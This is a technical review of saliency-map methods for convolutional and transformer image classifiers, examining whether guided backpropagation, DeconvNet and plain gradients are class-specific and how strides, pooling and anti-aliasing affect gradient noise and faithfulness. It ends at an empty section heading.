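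For ImageNet, the group trained a network of 12 convolutional layers, four of them strided, with a total stride of 32. Its error was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%. DeconvNet could visualise units in the first three layers, even without an input image, but it produced no recognisable structure for higher layers. The group suggests that higher units respond to many different patterns, so a single picture can't represent them unless the method uses information from a particular image. DeconvNet normally gets that information from the pooling switches, which this network didn't have. Guided backpropagation gets it from the ReLU masks instead.

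To compare the methods with and without switches, they replaced the strides with 2×2 max-pooling after training, without changing the weights. Guided backpropagation worked equally well either way, while DeconvNet failed completely without switches. They point out that the network had not been trained with these pooling layers, which may have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage. They also visualised a network trained with max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

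Swapping the layer after training is a good way to isolate the effect of a stride, because the weights can't adapt to the change. But the evidence consists of pictures for a handful of images, each starting from the single most active unit. The experiment shows that DeconvNet depends on switches, but it only illustrates that guided backpropagation looks clean. Springenberg and colleagues never selected a second class for the same image, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether either map changes with the selected class.

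Later demonstrations also left class specificity untested. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied guided backpropagation to photographs of a wombat and a space shuttle in four networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101. They observed that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. All the maps were for the correct class, so maps that didn't depend on the class would have looked just as convincing.

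### Eight ways to run a network backwards

Mahendran and Vedaldi varied the components of these methods independently. At each ReLU, their backward pass could apply the mask, remove negative values, do both or do neither. At each max-pooling layer, it could send the signal either to the position recorded in the switches or to the centre of the window, giving eight combinations in all. With switches, the mask alone gives the plain gradient, removing negative values alone gives DeconvNet, and doing both gives guided backpropagation, which they call DeSaliNet. With neither mask nor switches, the backward pass uses no information from the input image, so a given unit produces the same visualization for every image.

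They ran all eight on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. The trilobite's edges appeared only when the backward pass removed negative values. The masks made the picture much sharper. The switches helped only slightly, and guided backpropagation without switches arguably gave a sharper picture than DeconvNet with them.

Sending the signal to the centre of every window works like the backward pass of a stride, because the position no longer depends on the image. The comparison therefore changes where a downsampling layer puts the backward signal but keeps the trained weights and masks. In this example, that change mattered much less than the ReLU rule. However, the forward pass still used max-pooling, so the version with masks and fixed positions isn't the true gradient of any network. The comparison also covers only how clear a picture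 looks for one unit, not how much the picture changes between classes.

### A different neuron with the same masks and switches

Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to show what a neuron responds to. They searched a large collection for an image that strongly activated the neuron, then ran the backward pass from that neuron. The choice of neuron therefore affected the result through both the selected image and the starting point of the backward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the image fixed to see how much the starting point contributes.

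They recorded AlexNet's masks and switches for one photograph and started the backward pass in three ways: from the most active neuron, from another neuron chosen at random among those that gave a nonzero picture, and from a mixture of all neurons with random non-negative weights. They did this for the last pooling layer and the class logit layer, using DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

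The maps barely changed, especially when the signal started at the logits. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that masks and switches largely determine the result. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted whatever recognisable object was in the foreground, even when another class was selected. DeconvNet, which uses switches but not masks, produced nearly uniform maps, so Mahendran and Vedaldi infer that highlighting the foreground requires masks as well.

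Because the plain gradient is linear, the map for a mixture of neurons is the same mixture of their individual maps. If the mixture's map looks like the map for the most active neuron, many of the other neurons' maps are probably strong in the same places.

This is the cleanest class switch of the three studies, because only the starting signal changes. The measurement is weaker, because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the pictures by eye. The example printed in the paper is also a photograph of a house, with no other prominent object for the map to highlight when the class changes, even if the method can respond to the change.

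Their pictures differed most visibly between layers. Maps that started at the last pooling layer covered only part of the image, while those that started at the logits covered all of it. They attribute this to the area of the image each unit can reach, which depends on filter sizes and strides, not on the learned weights. They confirmed this with a version that used random filters.

### How much of the image the masks and switches contain

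If masks and switches dominate the maps, they should contain a lot of information about the image. To measure it, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained inverse networks, which try to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output, and gave them the masks, the switches or both as additional input. On images not used for training, switches alone gave a 36% lower reconstruction error than masks alone. Using both gave an error 15% lower than switches alone and 46% lower than masks alone. In relative terms:

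| Additional input | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Masks | 1.00 |
| Switches | 0.64 |
| Masks and switches | 0.54 |

The switches therefore contain more information about the image than the masks do, although they contributed less to the clarity of the trilobite pictures. Both can be true because an inverse network learns to use whatever information it is given, whereas a backward pass uses the switches only to determine where values go.

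A network with strides instead of pooling has no switches, so by these numbers it lacks the more informative of the two records. Its masks might contain more information after retraining, but the experiment did not test this. A low reconstruction error shows only that the records describe the image well, and the signal passing through them can still differ between classes.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the masks and switches to the phase of a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. The phase gives the position of each wave's crests, and the amplitude gives the wave's strength. Keeping the phases and randomising the amplitudes leaves the edges of the original picture visible. Masks and switches similarly record where units were active but not how strongly, and guided backpropagation from a random positive signal still gives a recognisable picture. The analogy fits guided backpropagation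 and DeconvNet best because both keep the backward signal positive, like the activations themselves, while the plain gradient lets it change sign.

### Finding objects without a matching class

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used the maps to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. They computed the map for the highest logit and passed it to GrabCut, an algorithm that turns a rough guess about the foreground into an outline. The table gives the share of correctly labelled pixels and the intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover.

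| Map | Network | Correct pixels | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | AlexNet | 82.82% | 57.07% |
| Plain gradient | VGG-16 | 82.45% | 56.33% |
| Guided backpropagation | AlexNet | 82.31% | 55.57% |
| Guided backpropagation | VGG-16 | 83.29% | 56.25% |
| DeconvNet | AlexNet | 75.85% | 48.26% |
| DeconvNet | VGG-16 | 76.52% | 48.16% |
| Fixed blob in the centre | none | 78.97% | 46.27% |

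The plain gradient and guided backpropagation came close to the 84.4% and 57.3% reached by an earlier method that used much more annotation. DeconvNet did about as well as a blob that doesn't depend on the photograph. Sharper maps gave no clear advantage, perhaps because GrabCut leaves holes when a map marks only the outline of an object.

Only 215 of the 445 object categories in this test were among the 1,000 classes that the networks had learned, yet the maps often located objects for which the network had no exact class. Maps that mark the foreground in general would do this, but class-specific maps would do equally well as long as the highest logit, which the test always used, responds to the main object. This could happen if the network classifies an unfamiliar animal as a similar one.

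### Adding max-pooling to a random network

Nie and colleagues tested their theory on a random network with 256 filters of 7×7 pixels at stride 2, followed by a ReLU and a fully connected layer. The input was a photograph of a tabby cat. As predicted, guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture of the cat, while DeconvNet and the plain gradient gave noise.

They then added a max-pooling layer and kept everything else the same. DeconvNet now also gave a recognisable picture, while the other two maps looked the same as before. In a VGG-16 with random weights, which has max-pooling and many more layers, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the photograph in fine detail, and the plain gradient was again noise.

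This is direct evidence that a pooling layer can change a saliency map completely under one propagation rule and leave it unchanged under another. But the pictures show only the highest logit, so they can't show that DeconvNet produces the same picture for every class. That conclusion follows from the theory and from separate measurements on VGG-16. A random network could also hardly have revealed an effect of pooling on the plain gradient's class specificity, since its classes have no meaning and its gradient maps are noise with or without the layer.

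Nie and colleagues also replaced the convolution with 4,096 fully connected units, and all three methods produced noise. To see whether more units would help, they shrank the image to 64×64 pixels and used 70,000 units. Guided backpropagation still produced a worse picture than it did in a convolutional network with 64 filters. They take this as confirmation that small filters cause the crisp pictures.

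Some of the visible difference between the two networks' pictures may come from their resolution. The fully connected network has 5.7 hidden units per colour value in the image and the convolutional one has 5.3, so by the formula for the random network in the previous section, both should have about the same amount of noise relative to the copied image. But the convolutional network's picture has 12 times as many pixels, and a viewer averages over more of them when looking at the cat. The practical point still holds, because a fully connected layer needs far more weights to reach the same number of units per colour value.

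### Distances between two classes' maps

The main measurement in the 2018 paper is the average distance between the saliency maps for two random logits over 10,000 ImageNet images. Nie and colleagues computed it for a VGG-16 with random weights and for a trained one. In both networks, the distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation.

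The small distances are strong evidence that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are class-general in VGG-16, because maps that hardly differ pixel by pixel can't highlight different regions. The large distance for the plain gradient is much weaker evidence that it is class-specific. The distance was also large in the random network, where the logits don't correspond to objects, so the distance in the trained network doesn't measure how much of the difference is class information.

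*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) repeats the measurement with two fixed classes and finds another problem with it. Under deep Taylor decomposition, some images had identical maps for both classes, so the distance was zero. For others, one class had a negative logit and its map was zero everywhere, yet the distance was large.

In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) discuss a related measure, the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes. They rightly note that a good method should have a low correlation, but that this alone doesn't make it good.

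### The panda and the partly trained network

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice but enough for VGG-16 to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient's map for "busby" on the altered photograph looked very different from its map for "panda" on the original. The maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same.

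This is a demanding test for those two methods, since both the class and the activations changed and the maps still didn't. The result for the plain gradient is ambiguous because the attack also changes the ReLU masks, as Nie and colleagues note. A map for "panda" on the altered photograph would have separated the effect of the class from that of the masks, but they don't report one. The result is even compatible with Mahendran and Vedaldi's conclusion, because if masks and switches determine the map, changing them should change it.

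A further experiment shows which trained layers shape the guided backpropagation map in VGG-16. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As more convolutional layers received trained weights, more of the background disappeared. Once the trained part included the first layer of the last convolutional block, training the remaining layers made almost no difference. They also loaded all trained weights except those of one layer:

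| Layer with random weights | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolution of block 1 | Blurry |
| First convolution of block 3 | Clean, with much of the background |
| First convolution of block 5 | Clean, without background |

The early layers thus matter most and the layers that decide between classes least. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which introduced Julius Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, reports something similar for weights randomised from the top layer downwards. The plain gradient's maps changed, but guided backpropagation's did not, however many layers were random. According to *When Explanations Lie*, the guided backpropagation maps stayed identical with random early layers only because of a bug in the code. With the bug corrected, they still stay the same when only the last layer is random, which agrees with Nie and colleagues' results.

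These tests change the weights, not the selected class. They make it very likely that guided backpropagation's maps are not class-specific, because a map that doesn't depend on the last layer can't depend on which class was selected. The plain gradient does change when the weights are randomized, but this doesn't show that its maps are class-specific.

### Two verdicts on the plain gradient

The disagreement went almost unnoticed at first. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi among those who had earlier observed that the plain gradient is sensitive to the class, although the 2016 paper concludes the opposite. Also in 2018, Gu and colleagues wrote that earlier work had proven the maps of all three methods to be non-discriminative. Rebuffi and colleagues, including Vedaldi, later restated the 2016 finding for all three methods and described it as qualitative. In *Rethinking Positive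 Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) point out that the literature contradicts itself and leave the question to future work.

One explanation is that Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at regions and Nie and colleagues measured pixels. A short calculation shows how both could be right. The gradient at pixel i is

gᵢ = Σₖ Jₖᵢvₖ,

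where only v, the class's signal at the last feature maps, changes with the class, and Jₖᵢ is the derivative of feature value k with respect to the pixel. Now suppose that the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn anew for each class. The gradients of two classes then have an expected product of zero at every pixel, so the maps are unrelated pixel by pixel. But the typical size of the gradient at pixel i is √(Σₖ Jₖᵢ²) for every class.

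For example, suppose a pixel on the house has derivatives of 3 and 4, giving a typical gradient of 5, and a pixel in the sky has derivatives of 0.3 and 0.4, giving a typical gradient of 0.5. Every class's map is then about ten times stronger on the house than in the sky, but the speckle differs from class to class. A viewer sees a speckled house whichever class is selected, even though the Euclidean distance between two maps scaled to length 1 is about 1.4, the same as between two maps of pure noise.

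Real class signals aren't random, because the weights for "dog" favour channels that respond to dogs. This can shift the map towards a dog when the picture also contains something else. Measuring the size of this shift requires experiments on pictures with several objects. Neither study had a suitable test, since the house picture has no second object and randomly chosen classes are rarely in the picture.

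Khakzar and colleagues ran such a test on VGG-16, the network that Nie and colleagues used. Their images come from PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlines of the objects, and each image contains objects of several classes. The pointing game computes a map for each class in the image and checks whether the map's strongest pixel lies on an object of that class. Khakzar and colleagues added a restricted version, which uses the map for the most likely class even when checking the other objects. If the maps depend on the class, accuracy should drop in the restricted version. For images with exactly two classes, a perfect method would drop from 100% to 50%.

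| Method | Pointing game | Restricted version | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 48.7% | 47.5% | 1.2 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 50.6% | 50.0% | 0.6 |
| Plain gradient | 52.7% | 45.1% | 7.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.1% | 48.9% | 25.2 |

The plain gradient follows the class from one object to another, but far less than Grad-CAM does. Noise probably accounts for some of the gap, because the strongest pixel in a speckled map can easily fall outside the object that the map mostly highlights. In the same paper, the rank correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes was 0.44 for the plain gradient, 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.03 for Grad-CAM. This correlation compares edge directions within small areas instead of single pixels. Khakzar and colleagues add that, in many images, the plain gradient's maps for different classes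 still looked the same by eye.

Other results fit this intermediate picture. *When Explanations Lie* reports a structural similarity test on 200 ImageNet images. Methods that lose the class scored very close to 1, while the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8, well above the score of about 0 for unrelated noise. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* shows maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over many noisy copies of the image to reduce noise. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, the maps for the two classes differed, but the "cat" map marked both animals.

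The treatment of signs may also explain part of the disagreement. Rebuffi and colleagues found that VGG-16's maps for the most and least likely classes were negatively correlated when they summed the colour derivatives with their signs. Reversing every sign in a speckled map produces one that looks much the same. But if both maps keep their signs and have length 1, the distance between them is 2, which is larger than the distance between maps of unrelated noise.

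Nie and colleagues also compared maps by eye, for the tabby cat in a trained VGG-16, and judged that the plain gradient changed greatly between the highest logit and randomly chosen ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi made nearly the same comparison in AlexNet and saw little change, so the difference between comparing regions and comparing pixels can't fully explain the disagreement. The two groups may have been looking for different things, since a new speckle pattern changes the map but not the object it highlights. Mahendran and Vedaldi also rescaled each map separately and compressed extreme values for printing, which hides differences in strength.

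The networks also differ. AlexNet starts with an 11×11 convolution at stride 4 and has overlapping max-pooling windows, while VGG-16 uses only stride-1 convolutions and non-overlapping max-pooling. If strides made plain gradient maps class-specific and pooling made them class-general, the maps should change more between classes in AlexNet than in VGG-16. The two studies' conclusions suggest the opposite, but the studies differ in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence against the idea. Running both networks on the same photographs, with several objects in each, and applying the same region-level measure would show whether the architecture contributed to the disagreement.

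## Experiments that replace strided and pooling layers in trained networks

AlexNet's first layer moves 11×11 filters across the image at stride 4. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used DeconvNet to visualize the features of AlexNet's first two layers, and attributed artefacts in the second layer to aliasing caused by the large stride. Aliasing occurs when a layer samples a fine pattern too sparsely, which makes it look like a coarser one. For example, a layer that keeps every second value of (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) gets (1, 1, 1), so the alternating pattern becomes flat.

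"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" retrained a network after reducing the first-layer stride from 4 to 2 and the filters from 11×11 to 7×7. The aliasing artefacts in the visualisations of second-layer features disappeared, and the top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is not among the five most likely predictions) fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. Because the filter size changed too, the experiment doesn't show how much the stride contributed. The visualisations also show what individual features respond to, not how a saliency map changes from one class to another.

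Later experiments changed the downsampling layers of image classifiers and measured the effect on the class gradient itself.

### High frequencies after each downsampling step

Muzellec and colleagues used a Fourier transform to measure how noisy the gradient is at each layer. Low frequencies represent broad shapes, and high frequencies represent detail that changes from one pixel to the next. For each layer, they averaged the strength of each frequency over all directions and fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. A steeply falling line means the gradient is smooth, and a flat one means it has a lot of fine detail.

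As the gradient passed from the prediction back to the image in ResNet-50, its spectrum became flatter at each downsampling step between blocks of layers and changed little within a block. An untrained ResNet-50 showed almost the same pattern, so the flattening comes from the architecture and not from what the network learned. In a version with average-pooling, the gradient was much smoother at every layer, though its spectrum still rose slightly at the highest frequencies.

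Muzellec and colleagues blame max-pooling, but their ResNet-50 test can't separate its effect from that of striding, because the average-pooling version also replaced the strided convolutions. A standard ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, close to the image. Keras's ResNet50V2 has more, but those between later blocks have 1×1 windows, so they take no maximum and only skip every second position. If Muzellec and colleagues used that version, some of the jumps they attribute to max-pooling come from striding. They also caution that values from different blocks aren't comparable, because the blocks work at different resolutions. The gap between two versions of the network at the same layer is therefore better evidence than the height of a jump.

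Their test on VGG-16 is cleaner because that network downsamples only through max-pooling. High frequencies again increased at each max-pooling layer, while the convolutions in between smoothed the gradient. With average-pooling, the gradient had less fine detail just after a pooling layer than after a convolution.

To see where the fine detail comes from, suppose a constant backward signal, (1, 1, 1, 1), reaches a layer that halves the width of its input. The last column gives the share of the sum of squares that remains after subtracting the mean.

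| Layer | Signal passed back | Share in fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 convolution at stride 2, weight 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1/2 |
| Max-pooling | (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 1/2 |
| Average-pooling | (½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 |

In an image, a stride of s makes the share 1 − 1/s², or three-quarters at stride 2. A stride of 2 puts all of it into patterns that repeat every two pixels. Max-pooling spreads it over many frequencies, with more at the higher ones. If the winning positions are random, the expected power of a wave that repeats every λ pixels is proportional to sin²(π/λ). Waves that repeat every two pixels then have twice the power of those that repeat every four, and about seven times the power of those that repeat every eight. This agrees with the rising curve that Muzellec and colleagues found after max-pooling in VGG-16.

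They also varied the stride of VGG-16's pooling layers. A stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, but going from 2 to 4 made no significant difference. The formula predicts something similar, since the share only rises from 0.75 to 0.94. However, a new stride changes the size of every later feature map, and they mention no retraining, so the altered networks may not have classified well. This is one of the few experiments that vary stride directly, but they measured only high-frequency content.

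Downsampling is one explanation for noisy maps. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* proposes another, that the noise comes from irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. One of its experiments replaced the top-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a block of random pixels. The block was useless for classification, but the trained network's gradient was still clearly nonzero there. In another network, background noise built up layer by layer as the gradient was propagated back to the image. The two explanations are compatible because downsampling affects how fine the noise is, while irrelevant features affect where it appears, so a gradient with no checkerboard could still highlight an irrelevant background.

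### Filtering out the high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, leaves the network alone and removes the gradient's high frequencies. It chooses the cut-off for each combination of network and method by testing many values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score. That score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so a higher value is better. These are the results on a separate set of 1,280 ImageNet images, before and after filtering:

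| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Input×gradient | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

For comparison, Grad-CAM scored 0.31 on ResNet-50, and RISE, a much slower method that hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the prediction, scored 0.41. Filtering thus raises the plain gradient's score from well below Grad-CAM's to just below it. But filtering made integrated gradients worse on ConvNeXt, even though the procedure could have left them unfiltered.

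Muzellec and colleagues attribute the vision transformer's smaller gains to its lack of pooling and striding. That can't be quite right, because the patch layer is itself a convolution with a large stride. ConvNeXt's results don't fit an explanation based on max-pooling either. It has no max-pooling layers, but its plain gradient had the lowest faithfulness of the three networks and gained nearly as much from the filter as ResNet-50's did.

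They also argue that the gradient's high frequencies are uninformative. A gradient should predict how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly, and in their test a filtered gradient predicted this almost as well as the full one. But the result depends on which image changes are tested. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3 and 1, and a filter replaces both with 2. If both pixels brighten by 0.1, both gradients predict a rise of 0.4. If the first pixel brightens by 0.1 and the second darkens by 0.1, the full gradient predicts a rise of 0.2 and the filtered one predicts no change. So the test can't show that the high frequencies are uninformative for every small change to the image.

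The filter did less well in a later comparison. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) added it to three gradient-based methods and computed the same kind of score on 1,000 ImageNet images. The score rose from 0.294 to 0.308 for the plain gradient, from 0.374 to 0.407 for integrated gradients, and from 0.343 to 0.354 for Grad-SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients.

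Their table labels these scores as ResNet-50 results, but the unfiltered scores equal the averages over four networks given elsewhere in the paper. The filter helped a little if the filtered scores are also averages, but it made the plain gradient worse if they are for ResNet-50, where the plain gradient scored 0.396 without the filter. Either way, the gains for the plain gradient and integrated gradients are much smaller than the 0.10 and 0.07 that Muzellec and colleagues found on ResNet-50.

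### Taking the stride out of a trained ResNet

Herdt and colleagues instead replaced the downsampling layers. Their surrogate for a stride-2 convolution is a 3×3 convolution at stride 1, followed by bilinear downsampling (which shrinks the feature map by averaging neighbouring values) and another 3×3 convolution at stride 1. They froze the rest of the network and trained each replacement to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced, using the original network's features as input. They used all the replacements together only after training.

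Their two other methods need no training. The backward hook averages four shifted gradients, as described earlier, and leaves the predictions unchanged. The forward hook runs the strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs. The averaged gradient is then the layer's true gradient, but the network's predictions change.

All three methods leave the network's first strided convolution unchanged, because Herdt and colleagues read their maps at hidden layers above it. In their ResNet-34 examples, the checkerboard was strong at the hidden layers, but the maps at the input looked smooth even in the original network. How much a stride disturbs a map therefore also depends on the layer where the map is read.

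The next two tables show ImageNet accuracy and the reduction in noise for the plain gradient, averaged over layers. Total variation measures the noise by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the rescaled map. The robust ResNet-50 was trained to withstand adversarial attacks.

| Network | Original accuracy | Surrogate | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.29% | 73.12% | 53.25% |
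| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 76.05% | 73.00% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.89% | 57.86% | 56.10% |

| Network | Noise reduction, surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.2% | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 14.1% | 18.7% | 20.7% |

The surrogate keeps almost all of the accuracy. The forward hook gives the smoothest maps but lowers ResNet-34's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so its maps explain a noticeably different classifier.

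Smoother maps were not clearly more faithful. Herdt and colleagues tested this with DeepLift, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a blank image. Averaged over the three ImageNet networks and their hidden layers, the scores changed as follows compared with the original networks:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | +2.1% | +11.8% |
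| Backward hook | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Forward hook | −7.0% | +44.2% |

So deletion got worse under all three methods. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on fewer pixels, because its strided convolutions give some pixels more weight than others, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. If that is right, smoothing away the checkerboard removes information about which pixels matter.

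### Anti-aliased downsampling

A third approach is to train the network with the smoothing included. Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) did this for networks made of B-cos layers in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*. For a given image, such a network acts as a single matrix. Its built-in explanation multiplies a class's row of that matrix by the pixel values, so a grid in the matrix appears directly in the map.

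They replaced each stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution followed by one of two anti-aliased downsampling steps. BlurPool blurs the feature map before discarding positions. ASAP computes the map's Fourier transform, removes the frequencies that the smaller map can't represent and transforms the result back. In their examples, either step removed the grid from the saliency maps.

Arya and colleagues attribute the grid to aliasing in the forward pass, but a stride can also produce a grid in the gradients without any aliasing. A uniformly grey image has no fine pattern to alias, yet the weights of a strided convolution still reach some of its pixels more often than others. Blurring helps with both problems because the gradients also pass through the blur, which fills in the gaps left by the stride.

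The test images were chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. One measure is the share of the saliency map's positive values that falls inside the boxes. The other is the intersection over union between the boxes and the pixels above half the map's maximum. All values are averages over 15 training runs.

| Dataset and network | Measure | Strided | BlurPool | ASAP |
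|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, ResNet-50 | Share in box | 24.1% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| | Intersection over union | 4.7% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| Pneumonia, ConvNeXt-base | Share in box | 18.6% | 20.1% | 21.9% |
| | Intersection over union | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 14 findings, ResNet-50 | Share in box | 9.4% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| | Intersection over union | 2.3% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The intersection over union roughly doubled for ResNet-50, but removing a grid pattern can do that without improving the map's location. Suppose a map fills a box of 100 pixels and nothing outside it, but a grid pattern keeps three out of four pixels below half the maximum, so the intersection over union is 25%. If smoothing evens out the values, the intersection over union rises to 100%, although the share of the map inside the box is 100% both before and after.

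The share in the box is the better measure of location, and its results are mixed. Arya and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the pneumonia data with six combinations of data augmentation and sampling. With both kinds of smoothing, the intersection over union rose in all six, but the share in the box fell in five. On the 14 findings, ResNet-50's mean average precision for classification also fell, from 53.5% to under 48%.

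The dataset with 14 findings comes closer to testing class specificity than the earlier experiments in this section, because each finding's map is scored against the boxes for that finding. For ResNet-50 the share hardly changed. For ConvNeXt-base it rose from 13.2% to 16.2% with BlurPool, but only to 13.4% with ASAP. Even the larger gain doesn't show that the maps for different findings became less alike, since the share would also rise if the maps concentrated on the parts of the chest where most disease appears.

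### Patch grids in vision transformers

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats a vision transformer's patch grid as itself a source of aliasing. To counter this, the method shifts the grid relative to the image several times and averages the realigned outputs. This is similar to Herdt and colleagues' forward hook, but the goal is stable predictions for each part of an image, not saliency maps.

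A coarse read-out layer can also make a map look blocky. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of Swin, PVT-v2 and MaxViT, which are transformers that shrink their feature maps in stages and, like ResNet, end in a 7×7 grid. Gradients at the pixels had no such blocks. On Swin, which computes attention within small windows, these gradients had a finer texture aligned with the windows, although this was observed in pictures and not measured.

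Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, try to remove the grid from the gradient. They start from the fact that much of a transformer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. For a single number, such a layer computes f(x) = a(x)·x, and its derivative is

f′(x) = a(x) + a′(x)·x.

The first term is the weight that the layer applied. The second describes how that weight would change, and Wróbel and colleagues drop it because it can be large and unstable. They then rotate the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, add a little noise, compute the map and rotate it back. They average 50 such maps, and because the patch grid doesn't turn with the image, its angle differs between the rotated-back maps and it mostly averages out. Shifting the image between steps reduces the artefacts in DeepDream for a similar reason.

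The next table gives scores on a grid test, which Wróbel and colleagues say checks whether the strongest point of the map falls on the target object. DeiT-III is a vision transformer with an improved training recipe.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 32.7% | 30.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 65.8% |

SmoothGrad, which averages over noise alone, barely helps. But DAVE differs from it in both the rotations and the dropped term, so these scores don't show how much of the gain comes from suppressing the patch grid.

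Wróbel and colleagues also report scores for two B-cos transformers, one of which begins with ordinary convolutions (a convolutional stem). This comparison is useful here because the models' early layers differ and the test targets a particular object.

| Method | Without convolutional stem | With convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 58.0% | 57.7% |
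| SmoothGrad | 60.3% | 61.3% |
| Built-in B-cos explanation | 79.7% | 87.7% |

The built-in explanation improved by 8 percentage points with the stem, and Wróbel and colleagues found it comparatively noisy without one. The methods based on the true gradient hardly changed. A stem also changes filter sizes, depth and learned weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stride. Still, there is no sign here that a very large first stride makes gradient maps better or worse at locating the right object.

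### No comparison between two classes

None of these experiments changes only the stride and compares the resulting maps across classes. Muzellec and colleagues and Herdt and colleagues come closest to isolating the downsampling layers, but they measure noise and faithfulness. For their ImageNet classifiers, Herdt and colleagues computed maps only for the true class.

Noise can't stand in for the missing measurement, because removing it can push two classes' maps either way. Suppose a photograph has four pixels on a dog and four on a cat, with these gradients:

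- "dog" logit: dog (5, −3, 5, −3), cat (4, −4, 4, −4)
- "cat" logit: dog (4, −4, 4, −4), cat (5, −3, 5, −3)

The cosine between the two maps is 0.97, so they look almost identical. A filter that averages the values over each animal removes the shared speckle that was hiding the class difference. The "dog" map becomes 1 on the dog and 0 on the cat, the "cat" map becomes the reverse, and their cosine falls to 0.

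The opposite can happen too. Gradients of (3, −1, 3, −1) for one class and (−1, 3, −1, 3) for another have a cosine of −0.6, but averaging turns both into (1, 1, 1, 1) because they differ only in speckle, which the filter removes.

The order of the steps also matters. In the first example, taking absolute values before averaging gives 4 on both animals for both classes, which removes the difference between the classes. Muzellec and colleagues found that, for the plain gradient in ResNet-50, filtering the gradient and filtering the finished map both scored 0.28 for faithfulness. So two procedures that can have opposite effects on class specificity may get the same faithfulness score.

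Herdt and colleagues' surrogate would be a good starting point for the missing test. It removes most of the strides from ResNet-50 and lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and its frozen classifier head keeps the original weights for every class. One could compute saliency maps for each class in a tiled picture with both the original network and the surrogate, at the same read-out layer, and compare their grid-test scores.

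## Comparisons of trained architectures under the same method

Without such a test, the next best evidence comes from applying one saliency method to several trained networks. VGG shrinks the image only by max-pooling, ResNet mostly by strided convolutions, and ConvNeXt only by strided convolutions whose windows don't overlap. If stride had a large effect on class specificity, these families should differ consistently.

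### Maps for the two likeliest classes

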